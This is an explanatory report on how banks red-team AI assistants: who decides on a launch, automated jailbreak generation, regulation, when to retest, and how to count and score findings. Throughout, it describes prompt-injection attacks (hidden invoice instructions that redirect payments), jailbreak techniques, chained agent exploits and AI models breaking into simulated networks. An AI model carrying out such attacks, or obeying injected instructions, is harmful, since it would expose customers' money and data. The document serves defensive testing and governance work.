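It seems better for the red team to describe the danger and for a senior person to decide whether to launch and sign the decision. That person should not be the product's sponsor. Giving the red team a veto would make its warnings hard to ignore, but it would also turn every disagreement about how serious a finding is into a disagreement about the launch, and developers would have good reason to keep testers at a distance. Testers would also have to weigh a flaw against the product's benefits, which is not their expertise.

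Commonwealth Bank screens AI systems early to identify those that need extra oversight, and senior leaders and specialists review those before development starts. Before deployment, someone independent of the developer must review every model and an authorised individual must approve it. A technical committee may also take part, depending on the risk rating. The bank's AI Risk Committee offers "challenge and advice" on higher-risk uses, which sounds more like influence than a veto. The independent reviewer must be a separate team member, but the bank does not say that this person has to work in a different line of defence, so a close colleague of the developer might qualify.

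Whoever approves a launch needs the practical ability to stop it as well as the formal authority. The OCC framework applies a similar standard to employees who oversee an AI system's individual actions. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* reports that these employees must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt an action, and that clicking a button may not count as oversight. The same standard suits launch approval, since an executive who receives an 80-page file on Thursday for a Monday launch has the authority to refuse but little capacity to judge whether they should.

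### Internal teams, outside testers and automated tools

An internal team knows the bank's products and remembers what went wrong last time. It can also handle confidential data without a new contract. But it shares the bank's assumptions. If everyone at the bank believes that the payment system rejects mismatched names, the team may not think to check.

Outside testers have seen other firms' failures and risk less by being blunt than the bank's own staff do. They are not fully independent, since the bank chooses them, pays them and sets their scope, and a testing firm that hopes to be hired again may soften its language. They also need time to learn the system and, as the incidents involving Irregular showed, a clear agreement with the client about the test environment.

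A firm that has never bought AI testing may not know whom to hire or what to ask for. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot addressed this by pairing organisations that deploy AI with outside testers.

When the model comes from a supplier, the bank may need permission before anyone can test it. The OCC framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts give them enough rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate a supplier's system, and whether the supplier must warn them before it changes the model. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that many software vendors build on another company's model, so a bank can depend on an AI provider with which it has no contract. The bank remains accountable if the product fails.

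Automated tools can try far more attacks than people can. The most detailed account from a financial firm concerns the asset manager Vanguard, where a graduate student built such a tool during an eight-month internship. According to the University of Toronto's *Automating Financial AI Safety*, people give the tool starting questions, a list of behaviours to provoke and strategies for provoking them, such as emotional manipulation. The tool then runs an evolutionary search, which produces variations, keeps the more successful ones and varies those again. Finally, it reports the share of questions that drew an undesirable answer.

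The student ran it against three small open models, Falcon-3-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-3.5-Mini, with three objectives: toxic content, financial crime, and financial advice the model is not supposed to give. The search found harmful and non-compliant answers and allowed comparisons between models. Phi-3.5-Mini, for example, was easier to push into toxic content than Falcon.

The student also used the tool's output to train Phi-3.5-Mini further. Sixteen runs on the financial-advice objective produced 6,360 questions, and the training paired these with answers that other AI methods generated to follow Vanguard's conversation guidelines. The model became more resistant to attack, but the published account gives no success rates from before or after the training, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was or whether it extended to kinds of attack the tool had not generated.

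The experiment shows that a firm can turn its own conduct rules into thousands of test questions without writing each one by hand. It provides little evidence about a finished product, because it tested models on their own. Vanguard's project was research, and no client used the systems. Building a training set this way can take tens or hundreds of thousands of calls to a language model.

The project's account warns against treating the tool as a complete safety measure. The tool searches only within categories that people wrote, so it's unlikely to detect that an approval screen shows the wrong name if nobody listed that as a harm. The invented bank could sensibly have a tool generate variations on known attacks every night while people look for new routes to a customer's money.

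### What other firms have disclosed

Financial firms publish much more about their testing policies than about their test results, because a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers and perhaps claimants' lawyers. A firm that publishes nothing may therefore still run tests, and a published policy is weak evidence that a firm's tests work.

Commonwealth Bank, which is unusually specific about its policy, requires independent review and approval of AI *models*. It says only that *applications* using AI "may undergo" security testing, such as penetration testing, before launch. These tests assess how both the model and the surrounding infrastructure respond to attack. They are the check most likely to catch a malicious invoice, but they are optional, at least on paper.

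The bank does not publish how many applications it tested, what it found or whether it has ever stopped a launch. It also leaves out employees' own use of AI and the assistants they create for internal work. The bank may well red-team every important customer-facing application before launch, and its use of the word "may" could be legal caution.

The bank does describe one control in its customer chatbot, Ceba. When Ceba uses a language model to answer a question from information on the bank's website, a guardrail compares the answer with the retrieved text and flags statements that the text does not support. This addresses invented answers but would not catch errors in the retrieved text, because an answer that repeated them would still match it.

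JPMorganChase's Fence framework uses synthetic (artificially generated) data to build guardrails for each use of AI. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026), in *Strengthening LLM guardrails with synthetic data generation*, write that it deals with invented answers, off-topic conversations and prompt injection. They say it does better than existing industry products on the bank's internal benchmarks, but they publish no figures.

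The claim is plausible, given how badly general-purpose guardrails did in the Bloomberg team's experiment. But nobody outside JPMorganChase can tell how good Fence is without the false-alarm rate and a description of the test data. If the bank generated its test examples the same way as its training examples, the scores could also overstate how well Fence works.

The bank does give numbers for another tool, which helps its engineers write threat models for new software. JPMorganChase's *Revolutionizing Threat Modeling with AI* (2025) reports a 20% gain in efficiency and an average of nine additional threats per threat model. Engineers use this tool before testing begins, when the bank decides which threats to consider. The additional threats could be attacks that the engineers would have missed or entries that they would reasonably have left out, and the bank does not say how many led to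 a change in the software.

Capital One researchers presented a survey of red-teaming methods for language models at a workshop in May 2025. The survey is a practical guide to the literature. It shows that the bank employs people who know the subject, but it does not describe how the bank tests its own products. Capital One's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* covers only training data. The bank customises open-source models, using datasets of more than 20 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Further training can change which requests a model refuses, so the original developer's safety tests may not apply to the customised version. The bank would need to run its own tests, and the disclosure does not mention any.

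### What authorities ask for

US authorities published a lot on AI in finance in 2026, but most of it is voluntary. In February, the Treasury released a risk management framework for the sector, adapted from a general NIST framework. US Treasury's *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes it as a set of practical tools for evaluating uses of AI and managing their risks from development onwards. It contains 230 controls, a questionnaire to help a firm assess how far along it is with AI, a guidebook and a reference guide. Firms do not have to use it (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

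NIST's text on generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, is also voluntary, although commentators often describe it as mandatory. Leung (2026), in *TEVV for Generative AI*, tells compliance teams that it "requires" testing before deployment and that structured red-team exercises are "required". The mistake is understandable, because NIST phrases its suggestions as commands. One, reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework, begins "Establish a test plan and response policy". A bank can make such a suggestion binding on itself through its policies, or on a supplier through a contract. NIST's 2026 draft on benchmark evaluation is also only guidance.

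The model-risk guidance that US banking regulators revised in April 2026 is a weak basis for red-teaming. It excludes generative and agentic AI, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards. *Control 2.20 — Verification & Testing*, part of a practitioners' template for red-teaming AI agents, still lists the April guidance first among the texts it is meant to help firms comply with. The template may be good engineering, but a compliance officer who relied on that citation would be using guidance that doesn't cover agents.

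The OCC's November framework includes red-team testing, independent challenge and audit as evidence that a bank's controls work. It also says that validating a system once may not be enough if the model, its instructions or the supplier's service keeps changing. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued a discretionary framework for state examiners in September, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners*. Alabama plans to use it in examinations from 2027. New York's cybersecurity regulation already requires firms to assess their cyber risks, though that is not the same as requiring them to red-team. Guidance from September names AI as something that can materially change a firm's cyber risks, according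 to National Law Review's *State Regulators Sharpen Focus on AI Risk Management and Supervision*.

The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its high-risk category includes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, or that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Providers must test high-risk systems before release against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and must make them resistant to manipulation. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so a firm should confirm which date is in force before planning around either. The invented assistant neither scores borrowers nor prices insurance, so it would probably fall outside the high-risk category despite its access to payments.

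| Text | Status | Bearing on tests before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury-backed framework for financial services | Voluntary | Offers 230 controls for managing AI risk |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Voluntary | Suggests test plans and adversarial testing |
| US model-risk guidance, April 2026 | Not enforceable | Covers validation, but not of generative or agentic AI |
| OCC examiner framework, November 2026 | No new requirements | Treats red-team results as possible evidence that controls work |
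| State examiners' framework, September 2026 | Discretionary | Helps examiners ask about AI uses and their governance |
| New York cybersecurity regulation | Binding | Requires a cyber risk assessment |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with start dates under revision | Requires tests of credit-scoring and some insurance systems |

Voluntary guidance can still have consequences. ZwillGen's *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026) predicts that the Treasury-backed framework will become a reference point in examinations, audits and contract negotiations. According to KPMG (2026), a bank will not be criticized merely for departing from the April guidance, but it can be criticized for poor risk management that contributes to unsafe practices or a breach of law. Consumer protection law also applies whatever technology a bank uses. If the invented assistant misstates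 a fee, the bank may have broken a binding rule, even though no rule required it to look for the error before launch.

By June 2026, AI came up in every US bank examination, according to one unnamed source in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Supervisors asked about guardrails, human oversight and "kill switches". In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that supervisors were asking how banks can keep agents within their authority and shut them down. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from a serious failure.

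Regulators do not want to discourage all experiments. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, has asked for comments on how its examiners can tell controlled experimentation from unsafe adoption. A bank can help show that its experiment is controlled by testing the off switch before launch. The invented bank could have its red team start a batch of false payments in the sealed copy and time how long the staff on duty take to notice, stop the assistant and cancel any payments not yet sent.

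## How often to test, and when a result expires

A red-team result applies to one version of an AI system, attacked with the methods the team had at the time. If a bank tests its assistant in February, launches it in March and rewrites the assistant's instructions in April, the February report describes a system that customers no longer use. The bank therefore needs a rule for when to test again, and a date or event after which it stops relying on the old result.

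### By calendar, by change and continuously

**Calendar testing** means running a full exercise at fixed intervals, such as every six months, whether or not anyone has reported a change. It catches unreported changes and gives testers a regular chance to try new attack methods. But new risks can arise between tests. If a bank tests in January and adds a payment tool in February, customers could use the untested tool until July.

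**Testing on a change** happens before the changed version goes live and focuses on whatever the change could affect. This is the best way to keep a dangerous new feature from reaching customers, but it only works if someone notices the change and classifies it honestly. At Commonwealth Bank, an update to a model may need independent review and approval, depending on the "type and materiality" of the change. That is sensible, but a developer who wants to release quickly has a reason to call a change minor, so someone else should classify it.

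**Continuous automated testing** runs stored attacks, and variations on them, every night or after every edit. It mainly catches known flaws that have come back. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* (2026) describes how Ankit Gupta of the auto lender Exeter Finance and Shilpi Mittal of Tyson Foods tested AI assistants that summarise security alerts. They continuously ran automated scoring and simulated attacks to look for data leaks and unsafe use of tools. The pair reported that the assistants cut the average time to detect a threat by 36%, but the article gives no figures for what the simulated attacks caught. Their experience therefore shows that continuous testing is feasible but provides little evidence of how well it works.

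### Changes that should trigger a test

Six kinds of change should trigger at least a short test of the invented assistant:

| Change | Invented example | Earlier result it could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier replaces the model | The new model refuses the same requests as the old one |
| Instructions | A new line tells the assistant not to make customers repeat themselves | The assistant always asks customers to confirm a new payee |
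| Data source | The assistant starts to read customers' email | Outsiders can reach the assistant only through invoices |
| Tool | The assistant can now send messages to payees | A successful prompt injection cannot get data out of the bank |
| Permission | Small payments no longer need the customer's tap | The customer has a chance to stop a wrong payment |
| User group | The bank opens the assistant to small businesses | The threat model covers the people who will use it |

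Some of these changes look trivial, but even one new sentence can affect a language model's answer to almost anything, because the model receives all its input as one run of text. In conventional software, by contrast, a developer can often show that an edit to one function doesn't affect the others.

A change to the system can also make an old flaw more dangerous. Suppose the red team found that a hidden instruction in an invoice could make the assistant list the customer's recent transactions, and rated the flaw as minor because only the customer would see the list. If the firm later lets the assistant message payees, the same instruction could make it send the list to a fraudster.

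Changing a model's settings also counts as changing the system. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* describes a model with four "thinking levels", which let a firm use more or less computing on each task. If a developer lowers the level to save money, the model works differently under the same name, and the red team may have tested only the higher level.

The supplier may also change a model between releases. AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview against a simulated corporate network, and the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (another saved version of the same model) succeeded in 6 of 10. That difference could easily be luck, but the later checkpoint also beat a second network, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that notable jumps in capability can happen without a new release. A bank should therefore stay on one exact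 model version if its supplier allows this, and run a small, unchanging set of tests every day to detect unannounced changes.

Events outside the system can also justify a test. The obvious ones are an incident at the bank, an incident at another firm with a similar product, and the publication of a new attack method.

### The EU's three-year rule

The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), requires designated financial firms to carry out a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The supervising authority can ask a firm to test more or less often. Authorities designate firms based on their impact on the financial sector, their possible effects on financial stability, and their technology risks. Under the act, designated firms should be a small percentage of all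 firms.

Each threat-led test must cover several or all of the firm's critical or important functions. The firm assesses which ones to include, and the authority validates the choice. If a bank leaves payments out of one test, its payment systems could go six years without a threat-led test.

Article 24 sets a shorter interval for basic testing. It requires all financial firms except microenterprises to run "appropriate tests" at least yearly on every system that supports a critical or important function (European Union, 2022). These tests need not be red-team exercises. A bank in the EU would probably have to include the invented assistant, because it prepares payments. In *DORA*, Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, also lists testing after larger changes, incidents or upgrades among the act's requirements.

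A threat-led test every three years is a defensible minimum, because a firm's networks, staff and defences change fairly slowly and each test is a major undertaking. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers then have four weeks to write their report, according to *DORA Article 26*, an unofficial guide by DORA TLPT. The guide also allows ten weeks for the defenders' report and for "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders review the attack together.

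Yearly tests, and threat-led tests every three years, are a poor fit for AI systems. An assistant that changes materially every month will change 12 times between yearly tests and 36 times between threat-led ones. The requirement to retest after "larger changes" is of limited help, because few IT departments would count a one-sentence edit to an assistant's instructions as a larger change.

### Suppliers replace models and attackers get better tools

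Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 1 October 2026. About seven weeks later it replaced Argon with Gemini 4 Neon, the fourth Gemini 4 model in that time, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. A bank that started a threat-led test on the day Argon came out would still have been in the attack phase when Neon replaced it.

A firm may be able to stay on an older model for a while, but it has to plan for the day the supplier withdraws it. Google says Neon keeps Gemini 4 Carbon's protections against prompt injection. Carbon is another model in the family, but a bank moving from Argon would need to know how Neon compares with Argon inside its own assistant. Neon might well be harder to attack, in which case some of the old findings would no longer apply.

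A result can also expire while the system stays the same, because attackers acquire better tools. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to compromise it in every attempt. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

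The test conditions made the models' task easier than a real attack in several ways, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) sets out:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- A setup error let the models reach internal services from the start, although they had no login details.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an intrusion.
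- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the models had one narrow goal: to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). But the older model apparently faced the same network, so the test conditions probably do not explain why only the newer models succeeded. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing company Irregular also measured a large improvement. Success on one set of tests rose from 14% with GPT-5.6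 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

For the invented bank, the AISI result applies most directly to old penetration tests of the servers around the assistant, since it involved no chatbot and no malicious invoice. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That is more relevant to the assistant itself, and it gave a bank whose guardrails had held in January a good reason to test them again.

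Most criminals cannot use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off, but they can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards themselves. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects these models to have comparable hacking abilities during 2027. He cites an AISI estimate that they are four to six months behind the leading models. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

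Even a year is a long time between tests when AI cyber capability is growing this quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If that continued, the length would grow about sixfold in a year and 200-fold in three. The three-year figure is very sensitive to the estimated doubling time. AISI's previous estimate, a doubling every eight months, would give about 23-fold.

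The invented bank could let the assistant's result expire after six months, or sooner if any change listed in the table of triggers occurs or a much better attack appears. Six months is a judgement, but it roughly matches how long open-weight models take to catch up. The bank should also record which attacking model the team used and how much computing it was allowed. AISI found that raising the cap on computing changes how capable an AI agent appears, so an assistant that withstood an overnight attack with little computing might not withstand one with much more.

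### How far eight testers can stretch

The figures in this example are invented. A bank has 60 AI systems and eight red-team testers, who each work 44 weeks a year, for a total of 352 person-weeks. A full exercise takes six person-weeks, including the report and the retest, so the team can run about 58 a year. The bank could truthfully say that it red-teams almost every AI system once a year.

But if each system changes materially every month, there are 60 × 12 = 720 changes a year, and only about 8% of them receive a full exercise. A typical system spends eleven months of the year in versions that nobody has fully tested. To fully test every change, the bank would need about 98 testers.

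It could release changes in quarterly bundles instead. That would cut releases to 240, and the team could fully test 24% of them. But repairs would also wait for the next bundle, and a larger bundle is harder to test in six person-weeks.

It is usually better to set the frequency of testing by risk tier. In the plan below, high-risk systems get two full exercises a year, plus a one-week test by one person after each of the other ten changes. Medium-risk systems get one full exercise a year. Automated tests cover every change in all three tiers.

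| Tier | Systems | Changes a year | Full exercises | Short tests | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 10 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 220 |
| Medium risk | 20 | 240 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Low risk | 30 | 360 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upkeep of automated tests | | | | | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 720 | 40 | 100 | 352 |

Full exercises fall from 58 to 40, and the share of changes that get one falls to less than 6%. But people now test every change to the ten systems that could do the most harm, which seems well worth the loss. The other 580 changes get only automated tests.

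The plan still leaves little spare time. Twelve person-weeks for upkeep allows one working day per system per year, so the developers would have to write and maintain most of the automated tests. Changes also tend to come in clusters. If 30 of the systems use the same supplier's model and the supplier replaces it, 30 full exercises would take 180 person-weeks, or about half the team's year.

The automated tests in this plan are regression tests. After each change, a program repeats stored attacks and ordinary tasks and compares the results with earlier ones. These tests are fast and inexpensive, but they cover only the attacks and tasks someone has stored. For example, if the assistant starts to read email and all 2,000 stored attacks arrive through the chat window or an invoice, passing them doesn't show whether it can resist an attack sent by email.

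The program that marks the answers also makes mistakes. Developers who see the same tests every night may end up tuning the assistant to pass them, and the red team can reduce this risk by keeping some attacks to itself. Since a change can also raise a system's risk rating, the bank should check the rating before deciding that automated tests are enough.

### How to retest a repair

Article 24 of DORA requires firms to have internal methods for checking that they have "fully addressed" the weaknesses their tests reveal. If the weakness is a missing software update, the firm only has to check that the update has been installed. A repair is harder to check in an AI assistant whose answers vary, and the attack may stop working even though the underlying flaw remains.

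Suppose the bank's developers have added a filter to stop hidden instructions in invoices from changing the payee. The tester first runs the original attack several times on the unrepaired assistant to learn how often it succeeds, then runs it on the repaired version with the settings customers will have. Without the first step, a failed attack on the repaired version might be due only to bad luck or a mistake in the test setup.

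The tester might then try variants of the attack, such as photographing the invoice, translating the instruction, or splitting it across two documents. The attack is also worth combining with other findings, including ones the bank has dismissed as harmless. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. They initially thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, the full attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

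The tester has to repeat each attack because an attack that works half the time will also fail half the time. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing one success, a tester needs:

- 5 attempts if the attack works 50% of the time
- 29 attempts if it works 10% of the time
- 299 attempts if it works 1% of the time

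The number of test attempts needed depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If an attack works 1% of the time, a fraudster who sends an invoice to 10,000 customers could get about 100 wrong payments prepared, provided every customer uploads it. The bank should therefore pay for hundreds of attempts against the payment tool, while 30 might be enough to test for a rude answer. AISI has released optstop, a tool that saves effort by stopping tests once their estimates are precise or stable enough and continuing the rest.

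Finally, the tester checks that ordinary use still works. Honest suppliers sometimes change banks, and their invoices may say "please use our new account details". A filter that blocks the fraudster's instruction might block these invoices too. The tester should run several hundred realistic invoices through the repaired assistant, count how many it wrongly rejects, and repeat the ordinary regression tests. If the filter rejects one honest invoice in ten, customers will complain and the bank will probably loosen it within weeks, which should trigger another test.

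## What counts as one vulnerability, and how severe it is

The eleven vulnerabilities in the invented bank's board report could be eleven bad conversations with the assistant or eleven separate defects in it. Someone on the red team decided which results to merge, and another tester could reasonably have counted four or forty. The board can't interpret the number until it knows what rule the team used to count.

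### Five numbers from one exercise

A red team can count its results in at least five units:

- A **successful conversation** is one session in which the assistant did something it should not.
- An **attack pattern** is a method that testers can reword and reuse, such as hiding an instruction in a photographed invoice.
- A **harmful behaviour** is what the assistant did wrong, whatever method led to it.
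- An **affected component** is a part of the system where the harm appears, such as the payment form.
- A **root cause** is the underlying defect that someone has to repair.

Suppose the bank's red team runs a new exercise and records 48 successful conversations. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Harmful behaviour | Conversations | Attack patterns | Affected component | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
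| Prepares a payment to a payee the customer did not choose | 19 | 4 | Payment form | Payment tool |
| Prepares a payment above the customer's daily limit | 7 | 2 | Payment form | Payment tool |
| Prepares a payment for someone who only claims to have passed the security check | 6 | 2 | Payment form | Payment tool |
| Quotes another customer's document in a reply | 12 | 3 | Chat window | Document index |
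| Puts another customer's details in a summary for complaints staff | 4 | 1 | Staff summary | Document index |
| Total: 5 behaviours | 48 | 12 | 3 | 2 |

The team could truthfully report 48, 12, 5, 3 or 2 vulnerabilities. One defect is that the payment tool accepts the model's output as proof of authorisation, such as the customer having chosen a payee or passed a check, without verifying it against the bank's own records. The other is that the document index mixes customers' files.

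Real companies have had similar problems. In *You can't firewall a conversation*, Casey describes a Lenovo chatbot whose back-end systems accepted its requests without checking authorisation themselves. At the software company Asana, a flaw in the separation between customers exposed data across organisations. Casey works for F5, which sells AI security products.

The choice of unit also affects how much progress the bank appears to make. Suppose the developers change the payment tool so that it checks the bank's records. The team could then report that it has fixed two-thirds of the vulnerabilities (counting conversations or patterns), 60% (behaviours), half (root causes) or a third (components). Suppose instead that they leave both defects in place and write filters that block 11 of the 12 attack patterns. Counting patterns, the team could report 92% of vulnerabilities fixed, but a fraudster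 who thought of a thirteenth pattern could still get at customers' money.

For a launch decision, root causes are usually the most useful unit to count because they show how many repairs the system needs. The number of conversations mostly shows how long the testers kept going after their first success. But root causes are also the hardest to establish. A team without access to the code and logs would see five behaviours and might not realise that three share a cause.

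As a practical test, two results are duplicates if one repair would stop both. The CVE catalogue, a public list of known software flaws, similarly gives separate numbers, in general, to flaws that developers can fix independently. If the bank repairs the payment tool and one of the three payment behaviours continues, the team merged too many results and should split the finding.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test to study the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's rules for how AI shopping agents authorise payments. It listed 48 threats, meaning ways to attack the protocol rather than flaws in a particular product. It sorted them into five families by what the attack corrupts, then into smaller groups with the same attacker goal and the same fix.

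They also ran an automated threat-modelling tool once on each of five ways to set up the protocol. It produced 124 threat descriptions, but these matched only 32 of the 48 threats in the researchers' own catalogue, fully or in part. A description could match more than one threat, and several descriptions could match the same one.

### Why AI findings are harder to count

An attack on an AI assistant may work on only some attempts, whereas a conventional program that crashes on a particular file usually does so every time. A finding therefore needs a reproduction rate, such as "6 of 20 attempts", and the version and settings the team tested. Casey similarly says that engineers can't act on a report that the bot behaved badly, because they need the conversation's parameters and the conditions that triggered the failure.

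The number of attempts affects the count too. Suppose ten attack patterns each work 10% of the time. A team that tries each pattern once will find one on average. If it tries them five times each, it will find about four, and at 30 times each nearly all of them, even though the assistant hasn't changed. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) warns that if a program marks the replies, its mistakes can also push the reported success rate up or down.

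The fault may also lie in the model's training, where there is no line of code to correct. When Microsoft's red team got a model to produce illegal content by putting instructions in an image, it listed the weakness as insufficient safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the same explanation for a very different case, in which testers got a language model to help with a scam by assuring it that nobody would be harmed, then connected it to speech software so it could talk to victims. If a team accepts "insufficient safety training" as a root cause, almost every jailbreak of a model becomes part of a single finding, so counting such failures by behaviour is more informative.

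The count also depends on policy and law, which determine whether borderline cases are vulnerabilities. Suppose the invented bank's testers have recorded 30 conversations in which the assistant remarks that index funds are cheap. If the compliance department decides that this is general information rather than investment advice, all 30 findings stop counting, even though the assistant hasn't changed. They could count again if the bank launches the assistant in a country with stricter rules.

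### What the main schemes classify

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, maintains two widely used lists of AI risks. OWASP (2026) released the current list for applications that use language models in August. Its ten categories, as given in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, are:

- prompt injection
- sensitive information disclosure
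- excessive agency, or more tools, permissions or freedom than the task needs
- supply chain risks
- data and model poisoning
- unbounded consumption, which lets an attacker run up computing costs
- misinformation
- hidden context exposure, such as a leak of the assistant's standing instructions
- vector and embedding weaknesses, which are flaws in the kind of index many assistants search
- improper output handling, where other software trusts the model's output without checking it

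OWASP (2025) published the other list, for agents, in December 2025, and it is still current. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the language-model list treats the model as a component of an application, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The agent list includes goal hijacking, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and exploitation of people's trust in agents. An AI governance framework for the finance industry also includes the agent list (FINOS, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*).

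*ATLAS* (2026), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues what attackers do. Its July 2026 release has 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims at different stages, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each tactic includes techniques, the methods for achieving that aim. MITRE grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident. MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, ATT&CK, now overlaps with ATLAS because ATT&CK's October release added AI-focused techniques (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

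For conventional software, CVE lists individual flaws and CWE lists types of weakness. The US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores to newly disclosed flaws. Flaws that a firm discovers in its own systems often have no standard rating, as *From Description to Score* (2025) points out, so the firm has to rank them by its own judgement. The invented bank would have to do this for most of its red team's findings.

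The hidden instruction in an invoice would fit several categories at once:

| Scheme | Current version | What it classifies | Where the invoice attack fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for language-model applications | August 2026 | Risks in software that uses a model | Prompt injection, excessive agency |
| OWASP list for agents | December 2025 | Risks when a model acts through tools | Goal hijacking, exploitation of trust |
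| MITRE ATLAS | July 2026 | Attackers' aims and methods | Prompt injection |
| CWE | Updated regularly | Types of software weakness | Missing authorisation check |
| CVE | Updated continually | Individual known flaws | Probably nowhere, since the assistant is the bank's own |

Categories overlap even within one list. In the OWASP list for language-model applications, prompt injection is a method of attack, sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a design fault. A single finding can involve all three, so a team that adds up the findings in each category will count some of them more than once.

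In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), who lead the OWASP project, had three language models sort 6,639 publicly reported incidents into 20 candidate categories, then compared a sample of the labels with human judgements. When the models chose prompt injection, they were right 93% of the time. For hidden context exposure, the figure was 31%, partly because many attackers first extract an assistant's hidden instructions and then use them to write a better injection. For vector and embedding weaknesses, it was 13%. Newer models may not label more accurately, since none of the four frontier models in a follow-up comparison did better than the original method. A bank that uses a model to label its findings should have people check the labels before it publishes totals by category.

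A category's position on the list also doesn't measure severity. Three-quarters of the weight in the ranking comes from a survey of about 29 practitioners, according to Lambros and Wilson, and the rest comes from the incident data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection is at the top, although it would miss the top ten on the number of incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. This is plausible, but neither the survey nor the databases can measure how dangerous a particular injection is in the bank's own assistant. Hidden context exposure, for example, can range from trivial to critical, depending on what an attacker can do with the exposed material.

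### How CVSS grades a flaw

The usual scale for software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. In version 4.0, an assessor first answers five questions about how hard the attack is:

- Can the attacker work over a network, or do they need local or physical access?
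- Does the attacker have to get around a defence?
- Does success depend on conditions the attacker doesn't control?
- What access rights does the attacker need beforehand?
- Does a user have to do something, and how deliberate is it?

The assessor then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, low or none, once for the vulnerable system and once for other systems the attack reaches. The ratings for other systems are particularly important for agents, which can pass the damage on through their tools. The assessor can also factor in whether a working attack exists and how the firm has set up the system.

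CVSS has no input for how often an attack works. An injection that succeeds in 1% of attempts can get the same score as one that always succeeds, unless the assessor allows for the difference under another metric. CVSS also has no input for harm caused only by what the system says. If the assistant illegally recommends a fund, no data leaks, no record changes and nothing stops working, so an assessor who applied CVSS literally would score the finding zero.

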